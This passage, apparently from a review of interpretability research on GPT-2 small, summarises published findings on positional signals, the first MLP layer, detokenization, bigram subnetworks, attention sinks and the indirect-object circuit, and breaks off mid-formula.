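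Three of these heads attend to the first token and re-encode the position of the current token, according to the appendix of Adler and colleagues. Their main text instead describes all of these heads as moving the position of the token they attend to. The evidence suggests that L1H10 also re-encodes the current token's position, since the distance to the attended token adds nothing to the prediction once the current token's position is known. For L1H2, the two descriptions are nearly equivalent because the current and attended tokens are usually next to each other.

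Ten directions capture 99.8% of the variance in the positional embeddings that Adler and colleagues examined (positions 8 to 191). The last column of the table shows that little of the heads' positional output lies in these directions, so the heads don't simply amplify the original signal. This is hard to reconcile with the second helix, which stays close to the original's main directions. But the measurements used different texts and ranges of positions, and the second helix also includes contributions from every other component.

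To test whether the model uses the new signal, Adler and colleagues removed 20 directions from the five heads' outputs and left the original embeddings alone. The loss rose by 0.0117 nats, which raises perplexity by about 1.2%. Removing the same directions from other L1 heads raised the loss by 0.0003 nats, and removing 20 random directions from the five heads raised it by 0.0011. The loss rose most for tokens inside numbers, by 0.028 nats, and did not rise for the later pieces of words. Attention patterns changed most in L2. So the model uses the signal, although its effect on ordinary text is small. Adler and colleagues suggest that the signal gives later heads a cleaner version of the position, without token information mixed in, but they present this as an interpretation.

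### The acronym circuit

Attention to the first token also matters in acronym prediction, a task from Nanda's list. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) used 800 prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which the model should continue with W, V and Z. They chose obscure combinations so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Each word is split into two tokens, the capital letter and the rest of the word.

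García-Carrasco and colleagues found a circuit of eight heads. Four of them, L8H11, L9H9, L10H10 and L11H4, attend from the end of the prompt to the right capital letter and copy it. They call these heads letter movers. L1H0, L2H2 and L4H11 carry information about each capital letter to the next word, and L5H8 helps move that information to the end of the prompt. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the circuit did as well as the full model or slightly better. They also read part of the mechanism from the weights. When the letter movers attend to a capital with a space in front, their combined output matrices raise the score of the same capital without the space. The pattern is clear for the four heads together but faint for L8H11 alone.

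To produce the W, the letter movers need information about which capital comes first. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the positional embeddings of the first and third capitals, and the letter movers' attention hardly changed. It did shift when they swapped the amounts of attention from the two capitals to the prompt's first token in earlier heads. With both swaps, the average prediction for the first letter changed from the first word's initial to the third's, and most of the effect came from the attention swap.

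However, the first and third capitals are only four tokens apart, and positions that close have similar embeddings. Swapping the embeddings is therefore a weak intervention and doesn't prove that the table is irrelevant. If Adler and colleagues are right, the table helps determine how much attention the first token gets, and the mask could determine the rest. The attention swap also had little effect between capitals that were closer together, and it mattered mainly for the first letter. For later letters, the model can use the part of the acronym it has already written.

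### Place in a sentence and distance from a repeat

A word's place in its sentence is often more useful than its place in the whole text. In *Probing for Emergent Relative Word Representation in GPT-2*, Baldwin and Newkirk trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict a word's place in its sentence from the residual stream. On sequences of ten random words, the probe was right about 75% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But every sequence had the same opening, so much of the probe's accuracy could have come from absolute position.

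Natural text is a better test because sentences start at different points. Baldwin and Newkirk divided the positions in a sentence into groups of roughly equal size. With five groups, the probe was right 79% of the time on the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of English texts, and 64% on presidential speeches. With 20 groups, it reached 30% on the speeches, against 5% for guessing. A probe on an untrained model did no better than chance. The model's activations therefore contain information about position in the sentence, but only an intervention could show whether the model uses it.

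Another kind of relative position is the distance from an earlier copy of the current token. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, measured how attention varies with this distance by showing models 500 tokens in random order, then the same 500 again. Many heads attended most to the token just after the earlier copy, as induction heads do, and gradually less to the tokens after that. In models trained on WikiText-103, attention faded over about three tokens. Mistry and colleagues trained their own models of GPT-2 small's size, so the figures may not apply to OpenAI's weights. They also multiplied the positional embeddings by factors from 0 to 2 during training and got similar perplexities each time. A model can evidently learn to do without positional embeddings, presumably with the help of the causal mask.

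### Induction by arithmetic on positions

Induction heads can find the token after an earlier copy in at least two ways. In the usual account, a previous-token head such as L4H11 marks each token with the identity of the one before it. If the current token is "cat", the induction head looks for a token with the mark "cat". The alternative, which Transformer Circuits calls pointer arithmetic, works as follows:

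1. A head at position *i* finds the earlier copy of the current token at position *j*.
2. It copies the positional vector of *j* to position *i*.
3. A later head rotates this vector forward by one step and uses it as a query, which matches the key at *j*+1.
4. The later head copies the token it finds there into the prediction.

GPT-2 could use pointer arithmetic because its positional vectors are part of the residual stream, where heads can copy them. Many newer models can't use this method because their rotary embeddings apply position only inside the attention scores. Nanda's list includes the problem of finding the heads in GPT-2 small that use pointer arithmetic and reverse engineering their weights.

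There is little evidence for such heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which describes the model's circuit for choosing between two names, proposes that certain heads find a repeated name and copy the position of its earlier occurrence. That would be the first half of the algorithm, but the paper leaves checking the output weights to future work. It also reports that the circuit's induction heads pass on positional signals, but it doesn't investigate how.

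The model can still copy words after its position-embedding table has been averaged in groups of ten. A pointer taken from the averaged table couldn't distinguish *j* from *j*+1 within a group, so any pointer arithmetic that still worked would have to use the positional information that early heads add. To test whether an induction head relies on pointer arithmetic or previous-token marks, an experimenter could change the copied position at *i*, leave the marks intact, and see whether the head's attention moves. Researchers have not yet shown such a shift in any particular head in GPT-2 small.

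## The first MLP layer and the joining of word pieces

Removing one MLP layer from GPT-2 small usually makes the model only slightly worse, but removing the first one ruins it. Nanda's list of open problems includes the question of why this happens, and the list's public tracker shows no work on it.

### The damage from ablation

Nobody seems to have published the increase in loss from ablating each of the twelve MLP layers in turn. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, set the output of the last layer, L11, to zero on 500,000 tokens of WikiText-103. Perplexity rose from 32.3 to 37.7, an increase in loss of about 0.15 nats. For the first layer there is only a comment without figures. Under *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda wrote that ablating it "completely kills performance" and that ablating the others doesn't.

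Other experiments give the same ranking. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) removed whole layers, attention and MLP together, from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Removing the first layer made the models spread their predictions thinly over the vocabulary, while removing a middle layer usually did little harm. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) ablated small groups of weights involved in telling singular from plural. GPT-2 small's performance fell most when those weights were in the first MLP layer, and GPT-2 medium's fell most when they were in the first two MLP layers.

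*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that the first MLP layer was the only one that individually made a statistically significant contribution to the task of choosing between two names, even after further training on that task. The task mostly consists of copying a name from one place to another, which attention heads do, so the later MLP layers may matter more on other tasks.

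Some of the damage may come from spoofing, which is harm caused by the inserted zeros themselves. But ablating L1 or L2 also causes some spoofing, so it doesn't explain why the first layer matters so much more.

### A second embedding table

Nanda's answer is that the first MLP layer works as an extended embedding, a second lookup table for the current token. GPT-2 small uses one table for both input and output. If all twelve layers did nothing, and we ignore LayerNorm, the logit of candidate *v* after token *t* would be

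logit(*v*) = **e**ᵥ · **e**ₜ

which is usually largest when *v* and *t* are the same token. A commenter under the *Walkthrough* checked this on GPT-2's table and found that the top prediction was almost always the token itself. An empty model would therefore continue "cat" with "cat". Some layer has to move the vector away from the current token's row, and the first MLP is an early place to do it, with 4.7 million parameters available.

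On this view, the layer reads the row for "cat" and adds a new vector that later layers can use to identify the current token as "cat". Ablating the layer would then be nearly as bad as deleting the input. Nanda stated this with medium confidence and had not checked whether it holds in the larger GPT-2 models.

There is decent evidence that sharing the table has a drawback. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared models that have one shared table with models that have two. The open model OLMo-1B exists in both versions. After a linear alignment, its shared table had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output table and 0.53 with the separate input table. About 70% of the training signal for the shared table came from the output side during the first 1,000 steps. Multiplying the input side's signal by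 five made the table more like an input table, which suggests that this imbalance is a cause. However, the effect was tiny, and OLMo-1B is much larger than GPT-2 small.

An experiment on GPT-2 small itself supports the same conclusion. Someone reverse engineering the model by hand zeroed the token embeddings' entries in the 30 or so coordinates that matter most for position, and the loss went down. Training normally makes improvements this easy. But the experimenter changed only the input copy of the embedding table, and training can't do that when the input and output copies are tied.

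Tying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Pythia models have separate input and output tables, and their performance also collapses without the first layer. The comparison isn't exact, because removing a layer also removes its attention heads. A cleaner test would ablate only the first MLP in GPT-2 small and in Pythia 160M, which has the same width. If tying is the main cause, the ablation should harm Pythia's performance much less.

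### What would confirm or refute it

The hypothesis makes a definite prediction about how much of the layer's output depends on the current token alone. For each token *t*, a researcher can average the layer's output over many contexts to get a vector **m**(*t*). The output at any position is then

MLP₀ = **m**(*t*) + **r**

where **r** is whatever the context adds. If the layer is mostly a lookup table, **m**(*t*) should account for nearly all of the variance between positions.

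A stricter test than share of variance is to replace the layer's output with **m**(*t*) at every position and measure the loss, because even a small **r** could carry something important. If the table removed nearly all of the increase in loss caused by ablation, it would count as a replacement in the sense used earlier. The hypothesis would be wrong or badly incomplete if most of that increase remained.

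As another test, Nanda suggests averaging the outputs for a name such as "John" and inserting the result elsewhere. Later layers should then treat the token at that position as "John". They might not, because the original token's embedding is still in the residual stream and some heads may read that instead.

No one appears to have published these numbers for GPT-2 small on ordinary text. The layer plausibly acts as an extended embedding, and researchers often assume that it does, but the evidence is mostly indirect.

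### Joining the pieces of a word

A lookup table for single tokens can't be all there is in the early layers, because many words and names take up several tokens. Detokenization is the step that joins these pieces into a representation of the whole. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits " sapiens" into " sap" and "iens", and the model could join them as follows:

1. Before L0, the vector at "iens" contains only that token and its position. It could just as well be the end of "Aliens".
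2. An attention head at "iens" gives a high score to " sap". Kamoda and colleagues calculated the token-to-token part of this score from the weights, for all 50,257 tokens that could come earlier. In L0H7, " sap" scores highest for "iens", and "Al" comes second. The positional parts of the score add a preference for nearby tokens.
3. The head copies information about " sap" to the position of "iens", so the vector there now depends on both pieces.
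4. An MLP neuron responds to the combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each piece adds 3 to the neuron's input and the bias is −4. With both pieces present, the input is 2 and the activation about 1.95. With only one, the input is −1 and the activation about −0.16.
5. The neuron adds its output weights to the residual stream, where later layers can use them as a sign of the whole word.

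The fourth step needs the MLP's nonlinearity. A linear layer would respond half as strongly to either piece alone as to both, so it couldn't distinguish "sapiens" from "Aliens" as cleanly.

The evidence for GPT-2 small is strongest for the second step. Kamoda and colleagues studied where the L0 heads attend, but not what they copy or what the MLP does with it. They cite earlier work that found neurons for compound words in other language models, including some that respond to "Libertarian" when it is split into two pieces. No published work seems to trace a case in GPT-2 small from the pieces through particular neurons to the word.

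To find out which heads could do this in general, Kamoda and colleagues counted adjacent token pairs in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They then checked whether each head gives high token-to-token scores to the tokens that often come before the current one. They measured this with AUROC, roughly the chance that a token's real predecessor scores higher than a random vocabulary entry, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table's right-hand column lists the roles that the manual analysis mentioned above assigned to the same heads, also from the weights.

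| Head | AUROC for frequent pairs | Role assigned by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0H7 | 0.88 | Completing words |
| L0H11 | 0.81 | Unclear, perhaps context |
| L0H6 | 0.79 | Completing unusual names and code |
| L0H0 | 0.73 | Finding related words in the context |
| L0H4 | 0.69 | Completing words |
| L0H3 | 0.63 | Completing words |
| L0H10 | 0.62 | Finding the same or similar tokens |
| L0H2 | 0.55 | Finding related words in the context |
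| L0H8 | 0.44 | Finding related words in the context |
| L0H1 | 0.40 | Finding the same token |
| L0H9 | 0.40 | Unclear, perhaps the scope of the text |
| L0H5 | 0.29 | Finding the same token |

The two analyses agree about L0H7 and disagree most about L0H11, where the hand-made analysis found less structure than in any other head. The AUROC includes every frequent pair, such as "in the", so a head can have a high AUROC without being especially useful for words split into several tokens. L0H7 also favors rare tokens regardless of the current token. The rank correlation between a token's frequency and this part of its score is −0.68. This preference would help with detokenization if rare fragments narrow down the word more than common tokens do.

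These roles also affect how well the extended embedding should work as a lookup table. When L0H1 or L0H5 attends to the current token or an earlier copy of it, the information it copies still depends mostly on the current token, so the MLP's input does too. L0H7 brings in information from a different token. The lookup table should therefore work well for whole words and worse for fragments like "iens", and researchers could test this as another check on it.

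Most whole-word tokens don't need joining to the token before them, so something ought to turn the process off in those cases. Kamoda and colleagues point out that their account doesn't identify this mechanism, and they leave finding it in the weights to future work.

### How many layers the joining takes

Kamoda and colleagues suggest that, in a model with only twelve layers, the first layer may already contain the main mechanism. Results from other models make this doubtful. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split ordinary words into artificial pieces, such as "po" and "or" for "poor", and fed them to models. The vocabulary also contains the whole word, so they could compare the model's vector at the last piece with its vector for the whole word. Late in Meta's Llama 2 7B, the two were very similar for "poor" (a cosine of 0.91) but not for "error" split into "err"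 and "or" (0.48).

They then patched activations from a successful word into a failed one. When the two words shared their last piece, copying L1's attention output closed 53% of the gap. When the words shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output closed only 1%, but copying the MLP output closed 53%. So attention carries the information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the later one, much as in the "sapiens" example.

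Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, but over different depths. Models with rotary position embeddings needed one to five layers to close 80% of the gap, while models with a learned position table, like GPT-2's, needed five to ten. They suspect that heads in models with a learned table must first identify the previous token. They didn't test GPT-2 small, and the models they did test all had wider residual streams, of at least 1,024 numbers. But their explanation fits what researchers know about GPT-2 small, whose early previous-token heads are imprecise and whose very sharp one, L4H11, doesn't come until the fifth layer. If the pattern holds, joining word pieces would take up a large part of GPT-2 small, and studying L0 alone would miss much of the process.

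The method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it can't test words like "sapiens" that are always split into several tokens, which are the words where detokenization matters most.

### Bigram subnetworks

Other work studies bigram predictions, in which a model simply guesses the next token from the current one alone. After "San", for instance, "Francisco" is a good guess whatever came before. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for a small set of parameters that makes these predictions when all the others are set to zero.

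Their method gives every parameter an adjustable mask value between 0 and 1 and leaves the parameter itself unchanged. Training lowers the following quantity, while a gradual change in the settings pushes each mask value to one extreme or the other:

cross-entropy with the bigram probabilities + λ × (average mask value)

A larger λ makes the search keep fewer parameters. The embedding tables and LayerNorm are always kept and don't count towards the size.

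Chang and Bergen found a subnetwork of GPT-2 small that closely matches bigram statistics with 904,866 parameters, about 1.1% of the 85 million outside the embeddings. They measured the match by surprisal, the loss on a single token. The subnetwork's surprisals had a correlation of 0.952 with those of real bigram statistics, compared with 0.624 for the full model, which also uses the rest of the context. The best subnetwork of any size reached 0.979. A high correlation means that the same tokens tend to be easy or hard to predict in both cases, though the probabilities may differ.

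The largest share of these parameters is in the first MLP layer. The subnetwork also appears to matter for the full model. Ablating it greatly increased the loss and made the models repeat one frequent token. Ablating a random set of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. This gives a more specific reason why ablating the first MLP damages the model, since doing so may remove most of what the model uses to make even the crudest predictions.

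Chang and Bergen also measured rotation in the residual stream. For each layer, they fitted one linear map from its activations back to the token embeddings and another forward to the final activations, then calculated how far each map rotates the space. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the median rotation back to the current token from 0 to 56.2 degrees and reduced the rotation to the next-token prediction from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. GPT-2 small also has one sharp rotation, in the first layer.

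This could be compatible with the extended embedding account, which says that the layer represents the current token. A bigram prediction depends only on the current token, so a single lookup table could provide both the token's identity and the prediction. A rotation also preserves information, so later heads could still recover the current token. The accounts differ over whether later layers mostly use the current token's identity or a first guess at the next token, and the rotation can't show which is right.

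There is also a reason to be careful about the subnetworks themselves. The search is powerful enough to find bigram predictions in places where training didn't put them, as Chang and Bergen show with their own retrained copy of GPT-2 small:

| What connects the input to the output | Correlation with bigram surprisals |
|---|---|
| The full model | 0.680 |
| A subnetwork of the trained model | 0.987 |
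| A subnetwork of random layers, with trained embeddings | 0.974 |
| A subnetwork of a completely random model | 0.759 |
| One fitted linear map, with trained embeddings | 0.921 |
| Nothing, only the trained embeddings | 0.680 |

Random layers do nearly as well as trained ones once the trained embeddings are in place. Searches without a size penalty, like these, usually keep about half of all parameters, so this is an easier test than finding a good subnetwork with 1% of them. Still, much of the bigram information must be in the embeddings. The concentration in the first MLP also appears in untrained models, so it may reflect the architecture and the search more than what GPT-2 small learned. The ablation results are better evidence that the trained model uses these parameters. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full model makes a hidden bigram prediction and then refines it.

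Even if it does, the subnetwork's 904,866 parameters remain unexplained. This small part of the model reproduces a simple behaviour, but nobody has described how its weights predict "Francisco" after "San".

### The rest of the early layers

The context-dependent part of L0's output, **r** in the formula above, is largely unknown. It presumably includes the first signs of joined words and perhaps the topic information that L0H0, L0H2 and L0H8 seem to collect. The first MLP also changes the vector at the first position in an unusual way that matters for the attention sink.

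Less is known about the MLP layers of L1 to L3. Balogh fitted the best linear approximation to each MLP layer and found that the average size of the error was between 8 and 12 in L0 to L3 and rose to 44 in L11. The early layers therefore appear to be closer to linear, although a layer that writes smaller vectors would also have a smaller absolute error. Balogh also found one neuron in each of L1, L2 and L3 (numbers 2882, 2380 and 746) that fires mainly when the layer begins to depart from its linear approximation. This doesn't show what the neurons do. Removing a neuron in L11 that looked even more important had no measurable effect.

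The hand-made analysis was meant to provide the missing neuron-by-neuron account. Its author planned to explain all of L0 from the weights alone, then work upwards one layer at a time. The published part covers the embeddings and L0's twelve attention heads, but not the first MLP.

The author expected LayerNorm to make the next step harder. To simplify the calculations, the analysis replaced LayerNorm's changing divisor with an average, which made the attention scores in one example 0.5 to 1 too low. An error like that does little harm in attention, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. But a neuron's GELU depends on the actual value of its input, so the same error could turn a neuron on or off.

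## The attention sink at the first position

The first MLP layer also helps produce the most conspicuous pattern in the model's attention. Many heads put most of their attention on the first position, whatever token is there, and researchers call this an attention sink. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) measured it in GPT-2 small on sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97% did. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" and left it out of the rest of their analysis, because tokens seemed to attend to the first position by default when nothing elsewhere was relevant.

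In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink to particular weights. They cut 300 texts (English sentences, maths problems and computer programs) to 40 tokens each and measured attention from the second half of each text, since early tokens have few other positions to attend to. These later tokens put 56.3% of their attention on the first position, averaged over all heads in L3 to L10 (layers 4 to 11 in the paper, which counts from 1). Evenly spread attention would have put about 3.4% there.

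### A score that is the same for every query

Let **x** be the vector that a head reads at a position, after LayerNorm. The query at position *i* is **x**ᵢ**Q** + **q** and the key at position *j* is **x**ⱼ**K** + **k**, where **Q** and **K** are the head's matrices and **q** and **k** are learned biases. Multiplying out their dot product gives four terms:

8*s*ᵢⱼ = (**x**ᵢ**Q**)·(**x**ⱼ**K**) + (**x**ᵢ**Q**)·**k** + **q**·(**x**ⱼ**K**) + **q**·**k**

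The softmax compares the scores that one query gives to different positions *j*. The second and fourth terms don't contain *j*, so they raise all these scores equally and cancel out. The first term depends on both positions. The third depends only on the position that receives the attention:

Δⱼ = **q**·(**x**ⱼ**K**) = **x**ⱼ·**g**, with **g** = **Kq**

For each head, **g** is a fixed list of 768 numbers. If Δ is large at the first position, that position gets the same bonus from every query in the text. If the other 29 positions have equal scores, a lead of about 3.6 (after the division by 8) is enough to give the first position 56% of the attention.

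Ran-Milo and colleagues found that Δ is indeed much larger at the first position than elsewhere, across heads in L3 to L10. To explain why, they defined the effective positional encoding, which is the positional vector **p**ⱼ plus the first MLP layer's output on that vector:

EPEⱼ = **p**ⱼ + MLP₀(**p**ⱼ)

At the first position, three of the 768 coordinates (138, 378 and 447) have extreme values, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The entries of **g** also tend to be largest at these coordinates, so a few very large products make Δ large. At the other positions, the key that comes from the effective positional encoding tends to point away from the query bias.

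The effective positional encoding is an approximation, because its definition leaves out the token, LayerNorm and L0's attention heads. Ran-Milo and colleagues compared the first MLP's output with and without the positional vector. The difference had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the effective positional encoding at the first position. For the whole of L0, including attention and LayerNorm, the median similarity was only 0.76. At that value, about 42% of the squared length of the real positional signal lies in other directions.

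### The ten interventions

Ran-Milo and colleagues list ten interventions, one of which is the unchanged model. The table shows how much attention later tokens still put on the first position, using the same average over L3 to L10.

| Change to the model | Attention on first position | Share of sink left | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 100% | Baseline |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 25.1% | 44.7% | Necessity |
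| Replace the first positional vector with the second | 1.7% | 3.0% | Necessity |
| Remove all positional vectors | 9.9% | 17.5% | Necessity |
| Skip all MLP layers | 28.3% | 50.3% | Necessity |
| Zero the three key columns for the extreme coordinates | 36.7% | 65.2% | Necessity |
| Swap the first two effective positional encodings | 3.5% | 6.2% | Sufficiency |
| Swap the first two raw positional vectors after the first MLP | 55.7% | 99.0% | Control |
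| Zero the first token's embedding | 56.1% | 99.7% | Control |
| Zero three random key columns | 56.3% | 100% | Control |

The clearest result is that the sink disappears without the first token's positional vector, while the token's identity hardly matters. The other necessity tests are better evidence that a part contributes to the sink than that the sink can't exist without it. With no query bias, for example, the first position still receives seven times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Skipping every MLP layer is also a very imprecise test of the first one, because it removes the others too.

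The swaps exchange directions in the first MLP's output. If **m**₁ is that output at the first position, **û**₁ and **û**₂ are the two directions at unit length, and α = **m**₁·**û**₁, the swap is

**m**₁ → **m**₁ − α**û**₁ + α**û**₂

with the reverse change at the second position. If the effective positional encoding is sufficient for a sink, the second position should become one. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that the sink does move, but their figures only measure how much attention the first position loses. The control with raw positional vectors is weaker than it looks, because α could be small if the MLP's output contains little of that direction. Still, the raw vector clearly matters as an input to the first MLP, since replacing it there removes the sink.

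Ran-Milo and colleagues attribute the rest of the sink to unidentified secondary contributors. One candidate is a component shared by the residual stream vectors across positions. In the post *The Curious Case of the BOS Token*, Dial (2025) found that vectors at different positions were often surprisingly similar, with cosines above 0.5. A shared component would give **x**ᵢ**Q** a nearly constant part, which would act like a second query bias. This would explain why deleting **q** leaves almost half of the sink, but it needs testing.

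### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls such extreme coordinates massive activations. It loosely defines them as values in the residual stream that exceed 100 and are at least about 1,000 times the median. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token, while some other models also have them at full stops or line breaks.

In GPT-2 small, coordinate 447 reaches about 3,000 at the first position. On a short prompt, Dial slightly increased this coordinate just after LayerNorm, and attention to the first position rose in 99.9% of the combinations of head and position in layers 4 to 11. Decreasing the coordinate had the opposite effect. These results, from a different intervention, support the role that Ran-Milo and colleagues give to the coordinate.

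But the two accounts differ on where the large value comes from. Ran-Milo and colleagues emphasize the first MLP layer and say that later ones process the positional vector similarly but more weakly. Dial attributes the growth of coordinate 447 mainly to the MLP in layer 2, which is L2 here if the post counts from 0, as it seems to. Perhaps the first MLP marks the position and the one in L2 amplifies the mark. Skipping each of these two MLPs separately would show how much each contributes.

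It is also unclear why the value is as large as 3,000. When Dial continued training the released model, the value fell to about 1,000. The new run had reset the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, so Dial suspects that the optimizer's momentum contributed to the original size.

### Sinks in models without these parts

The circuit in GPT-2 small can't explain attention sinks in general, because models that lack its parts have sinks too. Llama models, for example, have sinks but no query bias. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained small models with and without positional embeddings. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 33% of heads had a sink in the model with a learned positional table, and 20% did in the model with no positional embeddings.

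MLP layers aren't essential for sinks either. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters. Sinks appeared in 46% of heads in the standard version and 74% in a version that replaced the MLPs with extra attention layers.

A model without positional embeddings can still find the first position because of the causal mask. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, describe how this works in Llama models. The first token can attend only to itself, while every later token averages several value vectors, which partly cancel out. In their simplified model, each value vector has length 1 and two different ones have an average dot product of α². The expected squared length of a head's output **c**, given attention weights *p*ⱼ, is then

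E‖**c**‖² = α² + (1 − α²) Σⱼ *p*ⱼ²

At the first position, the only attention weight is 1, so the result is also 1. A token that spreads its attention evenly over ten positions gets only 0.55 if α² is 0.5. Early MLP layers can detect and amplify this difference. Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a token in the middle of a text became a sink when it could no longer attend to earlier tokens. GPT-2 small's causal mask likewise leaves the first token with no earlier tokens to attend to, which might explain why the first position still gets more than an even share of attention when all positional vectors are removed.

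Massive activations are commonly part of how an attention sink forms, but they aren't necessary. In Llama-2, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), the first token's vector suddenly grows at the layer where the sink appears. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues added a normalization step to the output of each attention and MLP block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of sink heads barely changed. Dial trained a GPT-2 model with a separate learned vector for the first position in each layer. Activations at that position stayed between −3 and 3, but later tokens still gave it a lot of attention.

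### What the sink might be for

The most common explanation is that the sink lets a head do almost nothing. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head can't ignore every token. But if the value vector at the first position is short, the head can put its attention there and add almost nothing to the residual stream. Dial found that in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, the first position's value vectors are much shorter than the others.

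Training experiments on other models support this. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with its value vector fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key, and the loss was about the same (3.72 instead of 3.73). When they fixed the value vector at a large size instead, the sink returned to the first token. They also replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, in which the weights don't have to add up to 1. Sinks almost disappeared, without harming the loss in the small models. They came back when the researchers made the sigmoid weights add up to 1.

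Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the sink more specifically as a gate that lets a head adjust the strength of its output to the context. When they gave each head an explicit gate that depended on the current residual stream, the share of sink heads dropped from 46% to 6% at the same perplexity. A fixed gate left it at 41%. They also argue that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text by drawing attention away from distant tokens. When they computed the training loss only from position 1,024 onwards, 13% of heads had sinks, at the same perplexity. Ran-Milo and colleagues mention the related idea that sinks prevent over-mixing, where repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions too similar.

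Another possibility is that the first position supplies a useful constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B that the sink positions add nearly the same vector to a head's output at every token. They then trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each head. Most of the attention went to these, the massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as an ordinary one. But this doesn't show that the constant itself is useful, and the results with a value vector of zero suggest that a model doesn't need it.

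In GPT-2 small, some attention to the first position carries information. L1H3 and L1H8 use this attention to write the current token's position, and the acronym circuit depends on differences in how much tokens attend to the first position. But most of the evidence concerns early heads, and the large sink in L3 to L10 could work differently.

Two interventions on each head could help settle this for GPT-2 small. The first would set the value vector at the first position to zero while keeping all the attention weights. If the loss hardly changed, the head would be using the sink to do nothing. If the loss rose, the second intervention would replace the first position's contribution to the head's output with its average. The loss should then recover if the head needs only a constant, but not if it uses the varying amount of attention as a signal.

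It is harder to say why training produces the sink. In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, it emerged between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, and it didn't appear when there was too little training data. When the first two tokens of every training text were random, the sink moved mostly to the second position. Ran-Milo and colleagues studied only the finished GPT-2 small, so they can't say when the sink's circuit formed or which part came first.

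They suspect that sinks meet some computational need, and that training forms them from whatever parts a model has. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), Ran-Milo proves such a need for one kind of task, but it is unclear how much of ordinary text prediction resembles that task. Peng and colleagues found that models trained better when the sink formed earlier, which suggests that the sink is useful. But their improved models performed about as well as models with explicit gates, so the benefit may come from being able to reduce a head's output, whether through a sink or a gate.

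## Attention heads studied closely: name copying, copy suppression and induction

Many heads that usually attend to the first position do something more specific on certain text. Researchers have looked most closely at heads that copy the right name into a sentence, heads that stop the model from repeating a word, and induction heads. Some heads belong to more than one of these groups.

### The indirect-object circuit

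The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name of the indirect object, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* points out that a simple algorithm is enough: find all the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

On 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, the model gave "Mary" a higher score than "John" 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. But the average probability of "Mary" was only 49%, since other continuations, such as "the", are possible. This is probably why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the model on the same task.

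The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The table lists them roughly in the order in which they act.

| Class | Heads | Where they attend | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | From "went" to the first "John" | Mark "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
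| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | From the second "John" to "went" | The same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
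| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Varies | Mostly copy names if the name movers are missing |

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. They ran the model on a prompt with three unrelated names, took one head's output from that run, and passed it to a single receiver in the original run, such as the final logits or the query of a later head. All other heads kept their original outputs. If this reduced the lead of "Mary", the connection between the head and the receiver mattered.

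The three name movers have the largest positive effect on the logits. On average they put 59% of their attention on "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to. The team tested this copying by taking the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer and multiplying it by a head's value and output matrices, then by the unembedding. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

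The name movers would copy "John" just as readily, so the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) have to turn their attention away from it. They do this with two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first occurred. The team separated the signals by patching in S-inhibition outputs from altered prompts, and found that the lead of "Mary" roughly follows

lead ≈ 2.31 *P* + 0.99 *T*

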